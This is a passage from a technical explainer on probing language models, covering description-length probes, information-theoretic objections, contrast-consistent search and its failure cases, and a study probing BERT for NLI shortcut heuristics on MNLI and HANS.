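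The receiver also needs the probe. In the version of the method that is easier to implement, the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ sentence pairs in the first block, the total length is

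$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_s} -\log_2 q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_s$ is the set of pairs in block $s$, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before it. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which for HANS would be 30 pairs. Sending all of HANS without a probe would take 30,000 bits. If the vectors separate the two labels clearly, the probe becomes accurate after a few small blocks and the total is far lower. If the probe has to memorize, it stays inaccurate for longer and the total is higher.

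Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on the same layer with random weights, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

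### Comparing the probe with simpler sources

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model had before it was trained on NLI labels. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux therefore also ran their probes on BERT before fine-tuning, and logistic regression scored only about 60% on either dataset. The comparison shows how fine-tuning changed the CLS vector, but fine-tuning may not have created the information. It could already have been in other tokens' vectors and reached the CLS vector only later.

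Pretraining can account for much of a probe's score. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks on MNLI and probed them for the tense of the main verb. For one network, the probe reached 82% accuracy when the network started from pretrained word vectors and 61% when it started from random ones, with chance at 50%. So most of the tense information the probe detected came from the word vectors rather than from learning NLI.

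Another comparison leaves the model out and trains a classifier on features of the text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed language models for three properties of a user's request, such as whether answering it requires outside information. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right for 94% of requests, while a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the request did so for 83%. On requests with misleading wording, the figures were 60% and 39%. The probes therefore used more than the wording, but the text classifier achieved much of their accuracy on ordinary requests without the model. For NLI, the text features should include the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, the sentence lengths, and words such as "not", "if" and "probably".

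Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead. A representation might contain only what the baseline lacks, and then it would look worse than the baseline despite adding something to it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline features $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

One probe receives the baseline features $B$ together with the model's vector, and the other receives $B$ and a row of zeros. The difference in their performance measures what the vector adds to $B$. With this method, part-of-speech information in RoBERTa persisted into much deeper layers than simply subtracting a baseline score suggested, because only the part already available from the word vectors had faded. An NLI researcher could use word overlap as $B$ and measure what BERT's vectors add to it.

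### The information-theoretic objection

All these checks assume that reading a representation differs from learning the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny this. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a linguistic property $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

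$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, so on this definition researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and it makes little sense to penalize a probe for memorizing, as selectivity does.

Under this definition, processing a sentence cannot add information about it. BERT also almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so the original sentence can in principle be recovered from them. The vectors must then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. By the same argument, a powerful enough probe for NLI could reconstruct the premise and hypothesis from the CLS vector and do the inference itself, so its success would be evidence about the language rather than about BERT.

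Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors do. Because the probes had limited training data, however, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages and was lower in some, such as Basque. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out how to define ease of extraction.

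Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the goal. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, yet the readable version is obviously more useful. They prefer *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

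Here $Y$ is the label, and $f[r](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label after seeing the vector $r$. Processing can increase V-information, so BERT's vectors can contain more of it than the text does. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) also adopts V-information, noting that mutual information does not depend on how complex the relation between vector and label is. Voita and Titov's code length instead measures the effort of extracting the label directly.

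There is a strong case for measuring V-information with linear probes in fine-tuned BERT, because its classifier head is also linear. At the last layer, a logistic regression probe tests what a different linear head could have extracted from the same vectors. The case is weaker at earlier layers, whose vectors go to further layers rather than directly to the head.

Criticism of this kind may have discouraged researchers from probing. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. The number that probed BERT-like models fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, after an influential critique appeared.

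### Layer, token and pooling

A probe's score also depends on which layer the researcher probes. In BERT-large models that Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned on MNLI, probe accuracy stayed below 60% through the first 19 of 24 layers, then rose. They used layer 23 for their main comparisons because it was the most informative for logistic regression in preliminary tests. Delbari and Pilehvar used the last layer, which feeds the classifier head. Choo and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a layer for each property, and for Llama they chose layers 7, 14 and 16 of 32. Choosing the layer with the best test score instead would inflate the result.

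A higher score at one layer does not necessarily mean that the layer represents the property better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps the probe predict their parts of speech.

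The researcher can save the CLS vector, the last token's vector, or the average of all the tokens' vectors (mean pooling). Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux tried all three. Mean pooling gave the highest logistic regression scores, but their unsupervised probe barely exceeded chance with it, so they chose the CLS vector. BERT's head never receives the average, so a high score with mean pooling shows that the information is somewhere in the layer, but not whether it reaches the head.

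### Three designs

Studies that probe a model for shortcuts can differ in what they train the probe on, and this changes the question they answer.

| Design | Training | Test | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-dataset | HANS, with entailment labels | Held-out HANS pairs | Can some linear boundary separate the labels of this dataset? |
| Transfer | MNLI, with entailment labels | HANS | Does a boundary that works on MNLI also work on HANS? |
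| Shortcut-feature | MNLI, with high or low word overlap as the label | Held-out MNLI pairs | Can a linear probe read the overlap from the vectors? |

The two-number example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the first number tracks word overlap and the second tracks whether the hypothesis really follows. The training vectors, (2, 1) and (−2, −1), then resemble a version of MNLI in which overlap and entailment always go together. In HANS the overlap is always complete, so entailed pairs lie at (2, 1) and non-entailed pairs at (2, −1). The probe trained on the MNLI-like vectors assigns these pairs values of 2.0 and 1.2, classifies both as entailment, and scores 50%. A new probe trained on the HANS vectors from the same representation ignores the first number and scores 100%.

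Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used separate probes for MNLI and HANS, training and testing each probe on the same dataset. The scores therefore measure how separable the classes are within each dataset, not whether one boundary would work for both.

The transfer design comes closer to testing a fine-tuned model on HANS, but a low score has several possible causes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that fine-tuned models got 93.6% of high-overlap non-entailment pairs right in MNLI and 56.2% in HANS. It notes that HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, which could explain part of the drop. A transfer probe is tested on the same unfamiliar sentences. It may also learn a shortcut that the model did not. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found only a weak correlation between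 what probes and fine-tuned classifiers learn when two features coincide in the training data.

The shortcut-feature design cannot use HANS at all, since every pair there has full overlap. On MNLI, a high score shows that the overlap is encoded, which Lasri and colleagues call a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to use it. Singh goes a step further and trains one linear probe for the label and another for the overlap at every layer. If $w_y$ and $w_s$ are their weights, the absolute cosine similarity

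$$\frac{|w_y \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_y \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert}$$

is 0 when the two probes use perpendicular directions and 1 when they use the same one. A high value could mean that the model has merged the two features, but it could also come from the probes' training data. In the two-number example, overlap and entailment give the training vectors identical labels, so the two probes would be identical and the similarity would be 1, even though the vectors store the features separately. Training both probes on pairs in which overlap and entailment vary independently would remove this ambiguity.

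## How does contrast-consistent search work without labels, and when does it fail?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe that trains without labels, so it cannot learn the task from them as a supervised probe can. It looks for a direction in the hidden representations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoping to find out what a model represents as true even when its output is false. CCS often recovers the right answers, but it can also pick out some other property that divides the data in two, and a researcher without labels may not notice.

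### From one sentence pair to two inputs

CCS needs questions with two possible answers. The researcher writes each question twice, once with each answer, which gives a contrast pair. With one of Burns and colleagues' templates for entailment, the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor" become these two inputs:

- The doctor visited the lawyer. Question: Does this imply that "The lawyer visited the doctor", yes or no? **yes**
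- The doctor visited the lawyer. Question: Does this imply that "The lawyer visited the doctor", yes or no? **no**

The second input is the true one, but the training procedure never receives that information. The answer "no" covers both neutral and contradiction, as non-entailment does in HANS. Researchers using three-label data such as MNLI therefore have to merge two of the labels or drop one.

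The researcher runs both inputs through the frozen model and saves one vector from each, $h^+$ for the "yes" input and $h^-$ for the "no" input. Burns and colleagues normally used the last token's vector at the last layer. In a decoder, only the vectors of the answer word and the tokens after it can reflect the answer, whereas in an encoder such as BERT, any token's vector can, including that of CLS.

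The two vectors differ most obviously because one input ends in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe that merely detected the answer word would give every "yes" input a probability near 1 and every "no" input a probability near 0. Those scores are perfectly opposite, but they say nothing about the question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of the "yes" vectors from each "yes" vector, and the mean of the "no" vectors from each "no" vector:

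$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Suppose that a model's vectors have two numbers. The first depends on the answer word, and the second is 1 for a true input and −1 for a false one. With two questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", the subtraction gives:

| Input | Vector | Mean of its group | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
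| Question 1 (correct answer "yes") with "yes" | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Question 1 with "no" | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Question 2 (correct answer "no") with "yes" | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Question 2 with "no" | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

Subtracting the group means removes the answer word and leaves the truth of the input because the data are balanced. If "yes" were correct for both questions, the group means would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would also remove the truth of the input.

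### The loss and the final answer

The probe has the same form as logistic regression, here with weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$:

$$p^+ = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h^+ + b), \qquad p^- = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h^- + b)$$

Here $p^+$ stands for the probability that the "yes" input is true, and $p^-$ for the probability that the "no" input is true. Since there are no labels, training cannot compare these numbers with correct answers. It minimizes the sum of two other quantities, averaged over all contrast pairs:

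$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one of the two is close to 0. After training, the probe's answer is the average of its two estimates that "yes" is correct:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\big]$$

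| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Final probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Neither consistency nor confidence is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent (third row), and a probe can call both inputs false with great confidence (fourth row). Training starts from random weights, and different starts can produce different directions. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

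The first two rows have equal losses and opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one. This uses the test labels and slightly raises the chance level. On 400 balanced questions, a probe that guessed at random would average about 52%, because the researcher keeps the better of two scores.

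They also describe a way to tell which side is true without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The side where this joint statement falls is therefore the false side. This only works if the model represents the truth of such joint statements.

The final answer depends only on the difference between the two vectors. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out that $\tilde p$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is greater than $p^-$, which is when

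$$\theta \cdot (\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-) > 0$$

CCS can answer correctly even if no flat boundary separates all the true inputs from all the false ones, because the "yes" input only has to lie further along the direction than the "no" input of the same pair.

CCS's outputs are also poor guides to how likely an answer is to be right. On a set of yes/no questions, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave much more confident scores in the encoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, than in its decoder, even though its accuracy was 52% in the encoder and 98% in the decoder.

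### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including two for NLI. They compared CCS with the model's own zero-shot answers, calibrated by shifting the threshold so that each answer was equally common. As a ceiling, they used logistic regression trained with labels on both vectors of each pair. They also tried a simpler unsupervised method, which takes the differences between the paired vectors and uses the direction along which those differences vary most (the first principal component).

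| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| First principal component | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The 2022 result was surprising because a probe trained without labels could beat the model's own answers by four points.

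RoBERTa and DeBERTa are the models in the table most like BERT. Burns and colleagues had already fine-tuned both on MNLI because the zero-shot baseline needed answers, which encoders cannot easily give without fine-tuning. CCS does not require fine-tuning. On Amazon reviews, it reached 93.7% accuracy with a DeBERTa that had only been pretrained, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot baseline adapted to that model.

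CCS trailed logistic regression by 8 to 18 points in every model. Logistic regression uses the labels to find a direction that separates the answers, even a faint one, whereas CCS can only match it if the direction that minimizes the unsupervised loss is nearly the same. A CCS score below the supervised score is therefore normal and doesn't suggest anything unusual about the model or the data.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions. In UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They took this as initial evidence that CCS can find knowledge that the output does not express. But starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect on the output, so the model may have been reacting to the odd format. The prefix also hardly affected most of the other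 models.

Fry and colleagues conclude that the results of CCS come mainly from the contrast pairs, and that the exact loss matters much less. They compared CCS with randomly chosen directions. Across five datasets and activations from three models, the random directions averaged 63.9%, CCS 71.1% and a supervised probe 86.7%. Random directions therefore achieved about two thirds of CCS's lead over 50% without any training. If the paired vectors differ mainly in truth, most directions will pick up some of that difference. The principal-component method also does nearly as well as CCS, although it has no consistency loss.

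### Any binary feature can satisfy the loss

The argument for CCS was that truth is consistent under negation and that few other features in a model are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth in this way. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. It could be whether the premise has an even number of words. Now define a probe by

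$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$. Either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too. The final probability is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1 - (1 - h))] = h$. The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, but its answers depend only on the number of words in the premise.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any trained probe and any other way of answering the questions, there is another probe that gives those other answers and has the same loss. To build it, one replaces both of the trained probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever its answers differ from the others.

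This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which in its original form is low only when $p^+$ or $p^-$ is near 0. Replacing $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.04 to 0.01, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues take the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which makes the loss 0.01 in both cases.

The theorems show that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. BERT may have no direction that corresponds to the number of words being even, for example. But the proof does mean that a low CCS loss alone is no reason to think a probe tracks truth. Which feature CCS finds must also depend on the model's activations, the prompt and the training procedure, and nothing guarantees that these favour truth.

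### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the best of ten runs.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The principal-component method now mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many CCS runs, with 100% accuracy. Other CCS runs did not, though they differed only in their starting weights.

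Another experiment added a random opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the answer at the end of the prompt. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion distracted the probes only when it appeared several times.

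In a subtler version without that cue, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. For new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given, while the principal-component method still mostly gave the right answer.

Logistic regression did well on the same vectors throughout. For T5 on topic classification, it solved the task while all the unsupervised methods stayed near chance. The classes can therefore be easy to separate linearly even when CCS performs at chance.

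### How a word in both inputs can mislead the probe

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes the banana result to combinations of features that a model may also represent. These combinations do not cancel out when CCS compares the two inputs of a contrast pair, though the effect of the added word alone should, because both inputs end in it.

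Adding a third number to the earlier example shows this. The number is 1 when the input combines "yes" with "Banana" or "no" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. If each added word is equally common, the number averages zero among both the "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs, so subtracting the group means doesn't change it. The "yes" input has 1 and the "no" input has −1 in every "Banana" pair, and the values are swapped in every "Shed" pair. A probe that uses this number is consistent and confident on all pairs, but it answers "yes" to every question with "Banana".

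Laurito and colleagues propose to fix this with cluster normalization. They average the two vectors of each pair. Truth cancels out in this average, because one input of the pair is true and the other false, but a shared feature such as "Banana" remains. They then cluster the averages and, within each cluster, subtract the "yes" mean from the "yes" vectors and the "no" mean from the "no" vectors. In the example, the third number is 1 for every "yes" input in the "Banana" cluster, so subtracting the mean reduces it to zero.

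With the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on reviews with added words, and from 56% to 77% on reviews with Alice's opinion. Logistic regression reached 94% and 85%, respectively. The principal-component method improved from 51% to 81% with the added words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They could not reproduce the result about companies in any of three models, and in Mistral-7B only a few CCS runs followed Alice's explicit opinion. CCS is evidently more easily distracted in some models than in others.

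Cluster normalization does not remove the effect of prompt wording. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes score higher on difficult questions if the prompt tells the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues found the same effect on another dataset, where CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalization left both figures almost unchanged.

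In MNLI, CCS could pick up word overlap instead of entailment, as it picked up the added word "Banana". If the appended answer changes the vector differently in pairs with high and low overlap, CCS may sort the pairs by overlap. Its score would still exceed chance, because overlap and entailment are correlated in MNLI. A researcher could check for this by also scoring the probe's answers against an overlap label, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the added word.

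### What the confidence loss does

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that it does more than that when they removed each part of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, compared with between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone.

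They then blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions along which the training vectors do not vary at all. The consistency loss alone still did badly because the vectors vary very little along many of the remaining directions. Along such a direction, both inputs score about 0.5, so their probabilities add up to about 1 whatever the question is. The confidence loss moves the probe towards directions with high variance, where opposite scores are more informative. On film reviews, a probe trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

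This helps if the feature of interest is prominent and hurts if something else is more prominent. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, saving the vector either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for six of their nine datasets.

| Dataset | Answer word | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (is the city in the stated country?) | 99 ± 0% | 99 ± 0% |
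| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0% | 93 ± 0% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0% | 87 ± 7% |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14% | 85 ± 6% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 59 ± 6% | 48 ± 2% |
| RTE (does the text entail the hypothesis?) | 54 ± 6% | 54 ± 7% |

The two entailment datasets, SNLI and RTE, are among the hard cases for CCS. On SNLI, the result at the answer word depends heavily on the starting weights. On RTE, the result is close to chance at either token. CCS will probably score below the 71.2% average reported in 2022 when applied to NLI, because that average includes easier tasks such as sentiment.

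To get rid of the random starts, Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. Let $n$ be a direction of length 1. They look for the one that minimizes

$$S(n) = 2\sum_i (n \cdot \tilde h_i^+)(n \cdot \tilde h_i^-) = n^\top\big(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\big)\,n$$

where the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the centred "yes" and "no" vectors. If the two inputs of a pair lie at 2 and −2 along the direction, their product is −4, which lowers the sum. Positions of 2 and 2 raise it by the same amount. Positions of 0.1 and −0.1 are just as consistent, but their product is only −0.01, so a direction along which nothing varies gains very little.

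The best direction is the eigenvector of the matrix in brackets with the lowest eigenvalue, and it can be computed directly. A second version divides by the variance along the direction, so it no longer favours high-variance directions.

Both exact versions match CCS closely where CCS is reliable and generally fall within its range where it is not. At the answer word in SNLI, CCS scored between 49% and 90% over 30 starts, while the two exact methods scored 82% and 73%. In RTE, both scored 50%. An exact solution doesn't depend on the starting weights, but it can still miss entailment if another feature in the data is more contrast-consistent.

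The eigenvalues can help explain such failures. If one is much larger than the rest, the contrast pairs isolate a single feature. One eigenvalue stood out for Amazon reviews, whereas the values for SNLI were more evenly spread. The two largest stood out for COPA, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on the first direction. This direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. "His guests went hungry" scored high and "His guests were gracious" scored low, regardless of which was the more plausible result of a host serving dinner. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

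Something similar may have happened on RTE, where the first principal component of the differences at the answer word scored 49% and the second scored 68%. Llama-2 apparently encodes something related to the correct answer, but along a less prominent direction than the one an unsupervised method picks first.

### Stress tests with more realistic distractions

The early experiments added the word "Banana" to the end of film reviews, which is unlike real reviews, so they left open how often real data would mislead CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several related methods on features more likely to occur in practice, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B.

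In one experiment, a model saw two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one of them correct, and was asked which was better. One of the two, chosen at random, also had an added feature unrelated to correctness. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the added feature is to the model. Cluster normalization did not help appreciably in the professor test, which suggests that its success on film reviews does not carry over to every task.

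Other tests used features that the data already contained. Canavan and colleagues used political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods mostly recovered it. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly all of them still agreed with the labels for political leaning more than with those for factual correctness, so asking a model the right question does not ensure that an unsupervised probe will find the answer. The exceptions combined many principal components instead of relying on the first.

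*Three Concrete Challenges* also reports how CCS performs when its training data is unbalanced. When every training solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected from the arithmetic of subtracting the means. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data or better, and the same arithmetic doesn't explain this result. Balance matters for NLI because MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so merging neutral with contradiction makes "no" the right answer about twice as often as "yes", unless the researcher discards some pairs.

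Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The unsupervised methods were roughly as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. NLI datasets also contain pairs without a single right label, and a confident CCS score does not show that a pair has one.

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the probes more robust. One added a supervised loss on an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers), and the other combined many unsupervised probes. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

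### CCS as a search for prominent features

These failures count against CCS as a detector of truth, but they matter less if a researcher wants to know which features are prominent in a model. Schouten and Bloem argue that the method is more widely applicable because it can look for any binary feature on which the two inputs of a pair differ, not just truth. Farquhar and colleagues criticize CCS but also think that contrast pairs may remain useful for interpreting models.

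CCS is useful for studying shortcuts because high accuracy supports a stronger claim about how the model organizes the data than it would for a supervised probe. A supervised probe for entailment can use the labels to find a faint direction. CCS has no labels, so if it reaches high accuracy on the same data, entailment or something closely correlated with it must be among the most prominent differences between the "yes" and "no" inputs. That still doesn't show that the classifier head uses the direction CCS finds.

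A low score is much less informative, because the model may not represent entailment, another feature may be more prominent, or training may have ended at a poor solution. Logistic regression on the same vectors tests whether the model represents entailment, and repeated training from different starts tests whether the solution was poor. Scoring the probe against other labels, such as word overlap or the presence of a negation, tests whether another feature is more prominent, but only for features the researcher thinks of. The eigenvectors can suggest others, as they did with sentiment in COPA.

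Replacing a word can show whether a probe's result depends on what the word means. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) trained CCS on pairs of harmful and harmless statements that differed only in the word "not", then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models whose CCS scores had separated the two kinds of statement well, the replacement worsened the separation, so the probe had depended on the negation and not just on the presence of an extra word. The replacement had no such effect in models without a robust separation.

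An NLI researcher could also replace the words that decide an entailment, such as the "if" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", with a meaningless string. This leaves the word overlap unchanged, so a probe that tracks overlap should give nearly the same output, while one that tracks entailment should become less certain.

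## What did the two probes find in BERT?

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux applied logistic regression (LR) and CCS to the same vectors from BERT, before and after fine-tuning it on increasingly large samples of MNLI. They asked when the syntactic heuristics appear, how they develop with more training data and across the layers, and whether BERT still represents the right answer when its output is wrong. Their main measure, the probe gap, is a probe's accuracy on MNLI minus the same kind of probe's accuracy on HANS. Before fine-tuning, LR was slightly more accurate on HANS than on MNLI. After fine-tuning on 16,000 MNLI pairs, it was 14 percentage points more accurate on MNLI than on HANS. CCS stayed near chance on HANS until HANS pairs were added to the training data.

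### The fine-tuned models

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT-large-cased, a version of BERT-large that distinguishes capitals from small letters, on 25, 100, 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 pairs from MNLI. The largest sample is only about 4% of the MNLI training set. They also fine-tuned BERT on a mixed set of 8,000 MNLI pairs and 8,000 HANS pairs, choosing the HANS pairs from across the heuristics and subcases. The mixed set is as large as the largest MNLI sample, so the two resulting models differ in the kind of data they were trained on but not the amount.

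The MNLI samples contained only entailment and contradiction pairs, so BERT had two possible answers, matching the two labels in HANS. But a model fine-tuned on these samples alone gets no neutral pairs in training, and many of the non-entailed pairs in HANS are, strictly speaking, neutral.

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux trained every model for five epochs, in batches of eight pairs and with a learning rate of 0.00002. They fixed the number of epochs so that every model would train on each of its examples the same number of times, which they thought especially important for the very small samples. The number of weight updates therefore grew with sample size, from about 20 for 25 pairs to 10,000 for 16,000 pairs.

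### From sentence pairs to probe scores

CCS needs contrast pairs, so after fine-tuning, the researchers rewrote examples from MNLI and HANS as pairs. They took the phrase "Does it follow that" for their prompt from the HANS templates in PromptSource, a public collection of prompts. *BigBIO* (2022), a framework for biomedical language data, has a template with the same phrase. It puts "Given that" before the premise and "Does it follow that" before the hypothesis, and ends with "yes or no". The inputs in the BERT study probably had roughly this form, followed by one of the two answers.

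Both probes used the vectors that BERT computed for such inputs. To count CCS's correct answers, the researchers assumed that an input is true when it agrees with the dataset's label. They consider this assumption reasonable for NLI but not for every task.

An LR probe can score highly partly because it learns from the labels, so Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux added CCS to see which patterns are "genuinely latent" in the vectors. They interpret the LR gap as a measure of how far BERT relies on the heuristics, and a CCS gap as evidence that the heuristics are part of the hidden representations.

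In preliminary tests, CCS needed 1,000 examples to train adequately. The main scores are averages of five runs with 2,000 examples each. All five runs appear to probe the same fine-tuned model, rather than fine-tuning a new one each time.

No CCS score in the BERT study is below 50%, which suggests that the researchers assigned "true" and "false" in whichever way gave the higher score, as Burns and colleagues did.

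### The choice of vector and layer

The researchers compared three ways of representing an input, using MNLI examples and the models fine-tuned on 8,000 and 16,000 pairs.

| Vector | LR, 8,000 pairs | LR, 16,000 pairs | CCS, 8,000 pairs | CCS, 16,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 73% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Last token | 84% | 81% | 62% | 52% |
| CLS | 73% | 86% | 70% | 65% |

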